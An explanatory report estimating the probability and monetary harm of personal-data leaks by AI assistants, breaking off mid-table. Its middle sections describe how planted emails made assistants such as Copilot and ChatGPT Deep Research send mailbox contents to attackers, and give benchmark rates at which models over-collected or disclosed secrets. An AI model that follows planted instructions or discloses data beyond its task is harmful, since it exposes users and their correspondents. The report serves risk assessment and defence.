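# Valuing the harm of personal data leaked by AI assistants

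## What can an AI assistant that reads your messages leak?

An AI assistant is a language-model system that reads a person's email, messages or files and can act for them, for example by sending mail or opening web pages. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Teams, is one, and OpenAI's ChatGPT becomes one when a user connects it to a mailbox. An assistant that can read more is more useful, but it can also do more damage by passing information to someone who should not have it. Any such disclosure is a leak, whether an attacker caused it or the assistant made a mistake. Anyone deciding whether an assistant is safe enough to release needs to know how bad a leak would be, if possible in money, but there is no agreed price.

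### What the assistant can reach

Copilot answers a question by first searching the user's data for relevant material, which it adds with the question to the language model's context, the text the model works on at that moment. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) lists the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, the organisation's internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history as the places Copilot searches. In 2025, users could connect similar sources to Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads for five to thirty minutes and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* names Gmail, Outlook, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Dropbox, Teams and GitHub among them. Copilot's search also runs with the user's own permissions. As *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) points out, an attacker who gains control of it therefore gets the user's access to the organisation's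 data without logging in.

The best-known kind of data breach is the theft of a customer database. A thief copies a table from a retailer or an airline, with the same few columns for millions of people, such as name, address, date of birth and perhaps a card number. The company can look up which columns the table had, so it knows roughly what each customer has lost. A mailbox instead holds free text, often going back ten or twenty years, and few owners could list what is in theirs. It may include a biopsy result, a letter from a divorce lawyer, bank statements or a long quarrel with a brother. Taler adds security codes and password-reset links, which often arrive by email and can give access to other accounts.

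Much of what an assistant can leak from a user's messages comes from other people or concerns them. Correspondents are people whose data sit in someone else's inbox and who never chose the assistant, such as a friend who confided a miscarriage in a 2014 email. A customer database contains few such people, since most of those listed at least did business with the company that lost their details.

### Three routes by which data get out

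In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in an email, a web page or a file, and the assistant treats that text as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved documents as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions it should follow. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's report under the same title, names three things that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a channel for sending data out. An assistant that reads email always has the first two, since its user's messages are private and anyone can send mail to the user. Vendors can filter incoming mail for suspicious instructions and try to block the channels for sending data out. Microsoft did both, and researchers have bypassed both defenses more than once. A leak in which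 an attacker causes data to be sent out is called an exfiltration.

An assistant can also leak data without an attacker, by misjudging who may know what. In *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, Kamalika Chaudhuri gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to go through their mail and file the receipts from a conference trip. The assistant needs only a few taxi receipts but can see everything else in the mail. Chaudhuri's standard is data minimisation, which means the assistant should use only the sensitive information that the task requires. Her team built a test of this, AgentDAM, and found that assistants leaked a good deal of irrelevant sensitive information and that standing instructions to be careful did not help much.

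Whether a detail is appropriate to share can depend on fine distinctions between settings. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of assistants that operate a computer for the user, includes instructions meant to prevent inappropriate disclosures. They state that a thread with one's manager calls for minimal detail, that a family group chat is informal but still no place for medical or financial details, and that everyone invited to a calendar event, including people outside the company, can read its description. An assistant that moves a meeting as its user asked therefore reveals medical information to every invitee if it gives the reason, a hospital appointment, in the event description.

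Data can also leak from the provider, the company that runs the assistant. What the assistant reads passes through the provider's servers and may stay there. A software fault could show one customer's conversations to another, an employee could look at stored text without good reason, or a thief could break in. Providers may also disclose data deliberately. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines the policies under which major American AI companies refer users' conversations to the authorities on their own initiative, and follows the data through five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and the state's later use of it. People will disagree about whether such a referral is a leak. The police arguably should be told of a credible threat of murder, but probably not of a user's musings about an old drug habit, and still less of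 a friend's.

### When is a flow wrong?

The definition of a leak depends on what "should not have it" means. The most useful account is contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in work published in 2004 and 2010. In her account, people always share information within some setting, such as a surgery, a family or an office, and each setting has norms about what may pass to whom. A flow of information respects privacy when it conforms to the norms of the setting it came from. Privacy in this sense is different from both secrecy and a person's control over information.

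To apply the test, one describes the flow by five elements, which *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) lists as the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the constraint under which the information is shared, such as confidentiality or the subject's consent). When a woman tells her doctor about a lump, she is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, the information is medical, and the principle is confidentiality. Changing any one element creates a different flow, whose justification has to be examined again.

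*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies this to assistants that remember earlier sessions. A user can appropriately share medical information with an assistant to get health advice. But if the assistant later uses that information to draft an email to a colleague, it wrongly moves the information from one context to another. A check on access alone would miss the problem, because the assistant obtained the information legitimately.

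The test differs from a ranking of data by sensitivity, which can't settle whether an assistant may share an item in a given case. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) cites earlier survey work in which people rated secure identifiers, such as Social Security numbers and home addresses, and financial information, such as bank account numbers, as most sensitive. Yet Chaudhuri's assistant should put a Social Security number on a tax return and leave it off a claim for travel expenses. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* therefore counts sharing as appropriate only when the situation requires the item and the asker has a right to it.

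Prompt injection clearly fails the test, because no setting has norms that entitle an anonymous attacker to someone's mail. The test is more useful for judging the assistant's own mistakes and the provider's access, but it is also harder to apply there, since one assistant may serve a person as employee, patient, parent and friend in a single afternoon. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act does not deal adequately with systems that move between personal and professional contexts in this way.

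### Documented cases

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security companies reported a series of leaks in widely used assistants. All the leaks described here were demonstrations by researchers using prompt injection.

EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was the first such flaw to attract wide notice. The security start-up Aim Security found it, and Fortune (2025) reported it on 11 June 2025 as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim did not have to click on anything. An outsider only had to send an email. When the user later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve that email, follow the instructions in it and send data to the attacker. Anything in Copilot's context was at risk, including the chat history, the documents and messages it had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation. According to Ravia, no setting available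 to an administrator would have prevented the attack. The planted text told Copilot to pick out the most sensitive item it could find, which matters for estimating harm because the attacker would not have received a random sample of the mailbox. According to Willison, Aim had reported the flaw in January. Microsoft had rolled out the fix by the time the story broke, and confirmed that no customers were affected.

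On 18 September 2025, the network-security company Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Here too, a single email was enough. In the demonstration, the researchers put a message from a human-resources department in the inbox, and the assistant sent an employee's name and home address to a server the researchers controlled. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June, and OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), an entry in the public AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a flaw that "could have directly led to harm" but records no actual harm.

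PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published on 12 January 2026, describes a leak from Superhuman, an email program with a built-in assistant. When a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail, it followed instructions planted in an unopened message and sent out the full text of several other emails, including financial, medical and legally privileged material. In another run, a single response contained parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported the problem on a Friday night in December, and Superhuman had switched off the vulnerable features by Monday. Willison (2026) credits Superhuman with treating the matter as urgent. PromptArmor does not mention any victims.

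In June 2026 the data-security firm Varonis described SearchLeak, another flaw in Copilot, in the version that searches a whole organisation's data. The attack required the victim to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. According to Taler's account for Varonis, the attacker could then obtain messages, meeting details, security codes emailed by other services, and company files such as salary lists and acquisition plans. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* notes that the finding was a research demonstration, Microsoft had fixed the flaw, and nobody had reported criminals using it. Varonis found one more Copilot leak that summer, which TechRadar covered in August in *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

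On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, announced three new zero-click ways of getting data out of Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how they worked. Each attack began with an email that the victim never opened, and each sent data out through a different feature that made Copilot more useful: images in its answers, the documents it creates, and the tool it uses to run program code. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the last of them on 15 November. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and Cato knew of none.

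None of the five cases has a known victim. This is surely in part because the researchers reported each flaw privately and the vendors fixed it before publication. But the fixes took anywhere from a weekend to about five months, and anyone else who had found the same flaw could have used it during that time. Victims might also never learn of the theft. ShadowLeak ran entirely on OpenAI's servers and, Radware says, left no evidence on the customer's network. A vendor may well be right that nobody was affected, but outsiders have little way to check.

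These cases are also a skewed sample. The firms that found them sell security products and gain from alarming news, although the vendors' patches confirm that the flaws were real. These firms also look for attacks rather than misjudgments by the assistant. When an assistant tells a colleague slightly too much about somebody's illness, no researcher publishes a report, and the person who is ill may not find out. Leaks by misjudgment could be far more common than this list suggests.

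### Probability, severity and expected loss

Three quantities describe the risk. The *probability* of a leak is the chance that one happens, for a given user over a given period. The *severity* is the harm done by one leak, given that it happens, in money where possible. The *expected loss* combines them:

expected loss = probability of a leak × average severity

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant has ten million users and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of having their data leaked. If the average leak does $50 of harm, the expected loss is half a cent per user, or $50,000 a year in all. If the average leak does $50,000 of harm, the expected loss is $5 per user, or $50 million a year in all. The decision to release the assistant might well be different in the two cases, even though the engineering is identical.

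The probability of a leak is easier to estimate than its severity. Testers can run an attack or an ordinary task many times and count the leaks, as Radware did when it reached a success rate of 100 per cent before the fix. Estimating how often criminals will try also means counting events. Severity is harder to estimate because the five cases produced no known harm that could be priced. Security specialists score software flaws, but mainly on how easily an attacker can exploit them and what they do to the system. These scores also vary. Taler reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) gives Microsoft's numerical score as 6.5, or medium, and that of the American National Vulnerability Database as 7.5, or high. The two numerical scores differed over whether the attack needed any action by the user,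 and neither depends on whose mailbox was exposed.

Contextual integrity classifies flows of information as right or wrong but doesn't measure how wrong they are. An assistant that sends a woman's new address to the wrong delivery company has broken a norm, but she will probably never notice. If it sends the same address to the husband she fled from, she may have to move again, or her life may be in danger.

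## How often do AI assistants leak personal data?

In published tests, AI assistants leaked personal data in 0% to 99.4% of trials, depending mostly on the model and how hard someone was trying to get the data. These rates alone don't give a user's chance of suffering a leak in a given year, which also depends on how often the assistant encounters situations like those tested.

### Disclosure by mistake

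An assistant can disclose only what it has read, and it often reads more than it needs. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI agents on 1,182 routine tasks in sixteen fields, including healthcare, law and customer support. Nobody attacked the agents, and they could finish every task without accessing unneeded personal data. In one task, the agent needed two laboratory results and could request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which also held a national identity number and a home address. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, took in data the task didn't require in 6.77% of cases, the lowest share, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 51.95%, the highest. The study dates from June 2026, and newer models have since replaced all the Anthropic and OpenAI models it tested.

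Llama's low score is not strong evidence of discretion, because it finished barely half of the tasks. Across the ten agents, those that completed more tasks also tended to take in more data they didn't need (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two orders match exactly). Greater ability alone may therefore not make assistants more discreet. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was an encouraging exception, since it completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 but overreached in only 20.56% of cases. A standing instruction about sensitive data reduced that to 11.77%. The same instruction reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 48.22% to 36.47%.

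An agent that reads too much personal data leaks it only if someone outside receives it. Of the two measurements, only AgentDAM, the test by Chaudhuri's team, measures leaks. It checks whether an agent working on websites passes personal data on through a tool that sends or posts it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this kind of test misses data an agent fetches but does not pass on.

In *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant can keep a secret in conversation. They invented four small communities with 48 members and nearly 32,000 documents, including chats, blog posts and purchase records. They planted secrets among the documents and listed who was allowed to know each one. The assistant could search one member's documents and replied in that person's manner. A second language model, playing someone who was not on the list, then talked to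 it for up to ten rounds. Without special safeguards, the five models tested gave away a complete secret in 15.80% of conversations. GPT-5-Nano did so in 6.32%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 26.56% when the questioner asked outright. All five models date from 2025, and the OpenAI and Google ones have long been superseded.

Telling the assistant to protect secrets cut the average to 5.12%, a better result than AgentDAM found for such instructions. It also made the assistants share secrets more often with people who were allowed to know them. But the effect varied by model. Llama 4 Maverick's rate under direct questions fell from 18.72% to 0.46%, while Kimi K2's rose from 14.58% to 18.13%. With or without the instruction, the search step gave the model secret documents in more than 62% of the turns with someone who was not entitled to them, so all the protection came from the model leaving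 the secrets out of its answers.

The 15.80% figure could overstate or understate how often assistants leak secrets in ordinary use. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues go too far in thinking that much of the leaking is incidental. They point out that questioners who only steered the conversation towards related subjects learned the secret almost as often (15.28%) as those who asked for it (16.31%). But the indirect questioners were still trying to learn the secret, whereas a colleague who mentions eighties music usually isn't. The test also counted only complete disclosures, so it would have missed an assistant hinting at a resignation plainly enough for any manager to guess.

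The questioner's intent strongly affected how often older models leaked personal data in *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026). In scenarios designed to draw personal data out of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models, 83.3% of replies to a human recipient leaked some, compared with 12% in a version without the adversarial design. The adversarial figure rose to 94.8% when the recipient was presented as another AI agent, which matters if people's assistants increasingly deal with one another. The effect of an AI recipient is less certain, because a follow-up experiment supported it for GPT-4o but a similar check on Llama 3.3 70B did not.

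### Hostile conversation partners

*SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, November 2026) tested assistants in work group chats where every other participant was trying to extract their data. Each assistant could look up one confidential record with five protected fields, such as a surname and a date of birth, and had an explicit policy against posting any of them. The attackers, played by the model GLM 5.2, posed as colleagues. Each assistant faced a single attacker in 168 runs, one for each combination of 24 invented workplaces and seven conversational approaches. In another 168 runs, four attackers secretly worked together. Four attackers did no better than one when both had the same total budget of text.

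| Model under attack | Runs in which it looked up protected data | Runs in which it leaked any |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 100% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 95.2% | 58.9% |
| GLM 5.2 | 64.3% | 0.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 9.5% | 0% |

*Results against a single attacker, from Farajidizaji and colleagues.*

All five assistants had the same policy, so the differences come from the models. The two weakest leaked data almost every time they looked it up, typically giving the attacker most of the record in a single reply. GLM 5.2 looked up protected data in 64.3% of runs, as it was permitted to do, but leaked in only one run of 168. Treating retrieval as leaking would have overstated its leak rate about a hundredfold. PrivacyPeek's figures could be misread in the same way.

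The low rates are based on very few leaks. One leak in 168 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 0.02% and 3.3%. Farajidizaji and colleagues note that even Muse Glimmer, which leaked nothing in 336 runs, could have a true rate as high as about 1%. They also consider their rates conservative, because real attackers would invent emergencies and claim authority they did not have, and the attackers in the test were not allowed to do either. All five models have published weights, so anyone can run them. The test did not include the leading commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

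### Published rates for prompt injection

For those commercial models, the main figures come from the developers and measure prompt injection. OpenAI updated its results for the GPT-5.6 family on 3 August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, planted instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against its sister model Terra and 2.94% against Luna, another sister model. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. The 3.77% figure is the relevant one for a mailbox, since every leak described earlier began with text from an outsider. However, Sol is already an older model, as OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

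Anthropic's numbers look lower. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that reviewed the company's report on Claude Fable 5 in June, gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on the model as a coding agent, against 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attackers could adapt to the model's responses and had 200 attempts per scenario. In September Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of planted instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but also that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. On 9 November Anthropic replaced its earlier Fable and Mythos models with version 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the 0.41% figure is two versions out of date.

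The rates of 3.77% and 0.41% are not directly comparable as measures of safety, because the companies used different attacks and a coding agent does different work from an assistant that answers mail. The percentages may also measure different things. If 0.41% of single attempts succeed, and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If instead 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of 200 attempts succeeds, the attacker would almost always fail. A buyer needs to see how the success rate rises with the number of attempts. When VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures, only one had published this, for 1 to 200 attempts.

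Developers also benefit from reporting low rates, and their own testers may miss things an outsider would try. But developers sometimes test under harsher conditions than customers face. Anthropic, for example, tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in its products. The published rates could therefore be too low or too high, and they aren't reliable to two decimal places.

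### From a rate per attempt to a rate per year

TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are the shares of attempts that succeeded in the company's test environments, and do not directly measure the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how often attackers target users, and most users may never be targeted.

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* the number of attempts on a user in a year. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Therefore:

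chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Every input in this example is assumed. It assumes that *p* is 0.6%, the rate for GLM 5.2 against a single attacker, that a targeted user faces one attempt a month, and that attackers target one user in 1,000. A targeted user's chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − 0.994¹², or about 7%. For a user picked at random, the chance is 0.07 ÷ 1,000, or about 7 in 100,000. An assistant with ten million users would leak the data of about 700 of them in a year.

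The same assistant can thus have a leak rate of 0.6% per attempt, 7% per targeted user per year, and 0.007% per user per year. Much confusion about whether assistants are "safe" comes from quoting one of these rates as though it were another. The 7% is the relevant rate for a journalist with reason to expect attacks, and the 0.007% is the relevant rate for a company estimating its total losses.

The 7% estimate could be anything from 0.2% to 33%, given the range of true leak rates consistent with one leak in 168 runs. Using OpenAI's 3.77% leak rate for GPT-5.6 Sol instead gives 37% over twelve attempts. The number of attempts and the share of users targeted are even less certain, because they are guesses. A count of malicious instructions on public web pages would help, but only together with an estimate of how often assistants open such pages while they also have access to someone's private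 mail. Planted emails are harder for outsiders to count because only the mail provider and the recipient can see them.

The 7% figure also relies on the strong assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently. If 0.6% of users had an assistant set up in a way that always fails, and everyone else's always held, the average rate per attempt would still be 0.6%. But twelve attempts would then expose no more users than one, and a targeted user's yearly chance of a leak would stay at 0.6%. The true figure is probably between 0.6% and 7%, because some users' settings and habits make an attack easier. So 7% is the most one should expect if the average rate is fixed and attackers don't learn from earlier attempts.

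The same formula applies to leaks by mistake, but the inputs differ. No attacker has to choose a victim, and *n* is the number of ordinary tasks, which may be very large. Assume that an assistant leaks personal data in one task out of 10,000, far below any average in the tests above, and that each user gives it 1,000 tasks a year. About 9.5% of users would suffer at least one leak a year, more than a thousand times the rate in the example with attackers. Most of these leaks would be small, such as a needless detail in a message to a colleague, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging item in the mailbox. Mistakes would therefore make up almost all of the leaks counted, even if attacks did most of the harm.

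### What would move the figure

Attackers who learn from their failures would succeed more often. The 0.6% for GLM 5.2 is an average over seven conversational approaches, six of which never worked against it. The seventh worked once in 24 runs, or 4.2% of the time. Someone who used only that approach would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts, by the same arithmetic, though a single success is thin evidence for any rate. Persistence also helped in larger tests. VentureBeat cites an evaluation by the testing firm Promptfoo of GPT-5.2, since superseded, in which attempts to talk the model out of its rules succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% over longer conversations. In a public competition in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and Towards AI reports that nearly all the models failed within 10 to 100 attempts.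 Those models are old now and many of the attacks had nothing to do with personal data, but people who persist and share what they learn clearly succeed much more often than the rate for a single attempt suggests.

A flaw in the assistant changes the calculation more. While the flaw stays open, *p* may be close to 1 for anyone who knows about it, as it was for ShadowLeak, which OpenAI fixed about seven weeks after Radware reported it. If an attacker had known of the flaw throughout those seven weeks, and attempts on a targeted user arrived at random about once a month, the chance of a leak in that time would have been about 80%. The attacker would also have had little reason to stop at one user in 1,000, since the same email works on everyone and costs almost nothing to send. The average of 700 leaks a year might then come from many years with few leaks and one year with a very large number.

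Fixes lower the leak rate. When a vendor closes a flaw, that attack stops working for all users at once, which seldom happens with software that people must update themselves. New models also help. According to Digital Applied's figures, Anthropic cut the success rate of attacks on its coding agents to a fifth between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But vendors also keep giving assistants new abilities, and some of these create new ways for data to leak, as in the ReLeak attacks on Copilot. A rate measured in June may be too high by September because the model has improved, or too low because the assistant can now do more.

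Unnoticed leaks make the risk look smaller than it is. If victims discovered one leak in ten, the 700 leaks in the example would lead to only 70 complaints, and a provider that relied on complaints would estimate the risk at a tenth of its true size. Unnoticed flaws also go unfixed, so the attacks that leave the fewest traces can continue the longest.

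## What is privacy worth to the people whose data it is?

The leaks known so far have caused no damage that anyone could measure, so one way to estimate their severity is to find out what people would pay to keep their data private or charge to give it up. Economists have tried this since about 2000, and their estimates range from a few cents to $80 a month. The same person may give very different answers depending on how the researcher asks.

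### How economists find a price

In a stated-choice survey, people choose between imaginary products that differ in price and in how they treat data. If someone accepts a price $3 a month higher in exchange for a promise that nobody will read their messages, they value that promise at $3 a month or more. Such surveys can cover any sort of data, but people tend to overstate what they would pay because they don't have to pay it.

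In an incentivised sale, people sell real data for real money. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) cites an auction in which people named the sum they would need before revealing their weight or height. In a second-price auction of this kind, the lowest bidder sells and receives the second-lowest bid, so nobody gains by asking for more than they need. The answers are more trustworthy than survey answers, but no ethics board would let a researcher buy someone's mailbox and pass it to a criminal, and research budgets are small.

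Economists can also observe the choices people make in ordinary life. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment from January 2026, varied the banners that ask web users to accept cookies, the small files that let companies track them. With a neutral design, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. When the experimenters moved an option behind extra clicks, many users switched to one that was easier to reach. These choices reflect convenience as well as privacy, because someone who clicks "accept all" may only want to read the page.

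### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to keep data private, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the least they would take to give it up. Suppose an email provider scans its users' mail for advertising and offers to stop for a fee. A user who would pay up to $4 a month has a WTP of $4. If the provider did not scan mail and wanted to buy permission to start, the same user might demand at least $20 a month, a WTA of $20.

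Formally, let *u*(*w*, high) be a person's satisfaction with wealth *w* and high privacy, and *u*(*w*, low) the satisfaction with the same wealth and low privacy. Then:

*u*(*w* + WTA, low) = *u*(*w*, high)

*u*(*w* − WTP, high) = *u*(*w*, low)

In experiments with many kinds of goods, willingness to accept (WTA) is usually well above willingness to pay (WTP). Standard theory allows some gap, because the person selling privacy starts out better off than the person buying it, but it predicts that the two amounts will be very close for sums this small. The best-supported explanation for the larger gap is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The seller sees giving up privacy as a loss, while the buyer sees the money spent as the loss.

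For a leak, willingness to accept (WTA) is in principle the better measure, because the mail was private beforehand and neither the user nor the people who wrote to them had agreed to sell it. But most published privacy prices for apps and AI services measure willingness to pay (WTP), and they are probably too low for that reason alone.

### The gift-card experiment

Acquisti and colleagues tested for the gap at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Over three weekend days, research assistants stood at the entrances of two women's clothing shops and offered customers a gift card for completing a short survey about spending. The survey was a decoy for the real experiment, which was the choice of card the women made on their way out. They could take an anonymous $10 card or a $12 card whose purchases the researchers would link to their names. Choosing the $12 card therefore meant selling their purchase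 data for $2.

The 349 women who took part were divided at random into five groups. Four of them faced the same two cards, presented differently:

| How the women met the choice | Share who ended with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Held the anonymous card and could swap it | 52.1% |
| Held neither; the anonymous card came first in the description | 42.2% |
| Held neither; the identified card came first | 26.7% |
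| Held the identified card and could swap it | 9.7% |

*Results from Acquisti and colleagues.*

The fifth group served as an attention check. Its members chose between a $12 anonymous card and a $10 identified one, and 95.7% chose the anonymous card, which was better in both value and privacy.

About half of the women who held the anonymous card refused to sell their privacy for $2, while fewer than one in ten of those who held the identified card bought privacy for $2. Effort can't explain the difference, because swapping only meant dropping one card into a bin and taking another. The order in which the cards were described mattered less, and that result was on the edge of statistical significance.

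To turn these shares into prices, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that every woman who chose anonymity valued it at exactly $2 and that everyone else valued it at nothing. The average value is then 0.52 × $2, or $1.04, among the women who could sell it, and about $0.19 among those who could buy it. The ratio of WTA to WTP is therefore 5.47, compared with an average of 2.92 for ordinary private goods in a review of earlier studies.

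The ratio of 5.47 is imprecise. The $2 appears in both averages and cancels out, so the ratio only compares two percentages, and the smaller one is based on six women out of 62. Accounting for sampling error alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 12, which includes the 2.92 for other goods. The experiment is strong evidence that the starting point changes what people will do for privacy, but much weaker evidence that privacy differs from other goods in this respect.

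*How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (Winegar and Sunstein, 2019) reports a wider gap in a larger survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it. Respondents also asked for significantly more when reminded that the data included health information than when reminded that it included demographic information. These are survey answers, and respondents gave up nothing by asking for $80. Even so, the choice between the two figures would change an analyst's valuation of the same people's data by a factor of 16.

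### Prices for messages, contacts and bank balances

Few researchers have put a price on the privacy of messages specifically. The economists Scott Savage and Donald Waldman surveyed 1,726 people in seven American cities about what they would pay to conceal data from smartphone apps. According to CU Connections, a University of Colorado publication, the representative consumer would make a one-time payment per app of $4.05 to conceal a contact list, $3.58 for the contents of text messages, $2.28 for browsing history, $1.75 for the phone's identification number and $1.19 for location. Heavy smartphone users would pay more than others to conceal their contacts and texts, and young people would pay less for each of the five kinds of data.

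On these figures, consumers valued hiding years of text messages from an app at $3.58, about the price of a cup of coffee, and removing its advertisements at $2.12. The first figure is believable for keeping messages from an app maker, since most people presumably expect such a company to use them for advertising, if it looks at them at all. It would be absurdly low for keeping the same messages from one's employer, but Savage and Waldman did not ask about that.

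The price people put on privacy also differs by country and by type of data. Prince and Wallsten, in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms*, compared the United States, Germany and several Latin American countries. In every country, people valued financial and biometric information most, particularly bank balances and fingerprints. Germans put the highest value on privacy overall, largely because they valued financial privacy so highly. They wanted $15.43 a month to share their bank balance and $13.42 to share records of cash withdrawals. People wanted the least money for receiving advertisements, and the average respondent in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico would have paid a little to get them.

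The price people put on their personal data has two parts, which Lin (2021) separated with an experiment and a statistical model. The intrinsic part reflects a plain dislike of being known about. The instrumental part is the money a person expects to lose because of what the company will do with the data. The intrinsic part averaged between $0.14 and $2.37, depending on the demographic fact. People varied widely, though, and those at the top of the range often valued a fact about themselves more highly than the company did. A low average can therefore include a minority who care a great deal, often because they have more to hide. In another experiment, people asked for more money to reveal their weight or age if they thought the answer reflected badly on them.

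### Data that people give away

In field experiments, people often give away data for very little. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) studied thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the launch of a digital wallet for bitcoin. The researchers asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a pizza in exchange. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The students also chose among four wallets that differed in privacy and convenience. The order in which the wallets were listed influenced their choices, but their stated views on privacy did not predict which wallet they chose. Giving them more information about the privacy trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to those views.

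The pizza result is the most relevant to inboxes, because the students were giving away their friends' data. A user who connects an assistant to a mailbox makes a similar decision for everyone they correspond with. The result is weak evidence of what the friends would have charged, since nobody asked them.

People also avoid finding out what they are giving away. For *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, Svirsky (2018) recruited 621 people online for a survey about their health and finances. They could answer anonymously or log in with Facebook, which would show the researcher their name, picture, gender and email address alongside their answers. When participants were shown a direct choice between anonymity and a 50-cent bonus, 67% chose anonymity. In a separate group given a list of prices for giving up anonymity, most people turned down $2.50 and many refused even $5, the highest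 offer.

Another group had to choose between a bonus of 50 cents and no bonus, knowing that one of these options would end their anonymity but not which one. They could find out instantly and for free with a single click. More than half (56%) did not click, and only 40% kept their profiles private when doing so cost 50 cents. Many people who would have refused the money if told it would end their anonymity evidently accepted it when they could avoid finding out. The published version, *Privacy and Information Avoidance* (Svirsky, 2022), adds a comparison in which the hidden consequence was only money, and people did not behave this way.

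The 2018 experiment overlapped with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when the public learned that a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through an app. At the height of the scandal, 64% openly refused 50 cents, almost the same share as before. But more people in the other group clicked to see the consequences, and 58% of that group kept their profiles private. Forty days later, that share had fallen to 46%. The scandal seems to have drawn people's attention to the consequences without changing how much they valued privacy.

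The permission screen of an AI assistant resembles the hidden version of Svirsky's choice. Users can see the benefit immediately but have to click to find out who can read their mail. If most of them accept, that is poor evidence that they consider the risk small.

### Prices for AI assistants

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) provides the most detailed valuation for AI assistants. In June 2026, Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Each respondent chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, and could refuse both. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether humans reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its model on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

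Zou then estimated how strongly each feature affected the choice. In the model, the appeal of a plan is a weighted sum of its features and its price, plus a random element. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of price gives the feature's value in dollars:

value of a feature = weight of the feature ÷ weight of one dollar a month

People valued a promise of no human review at roughly $11 a month. The promise made them 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, while an extra dollar a month made them about 1 point less likely.

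| Promise | Average value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
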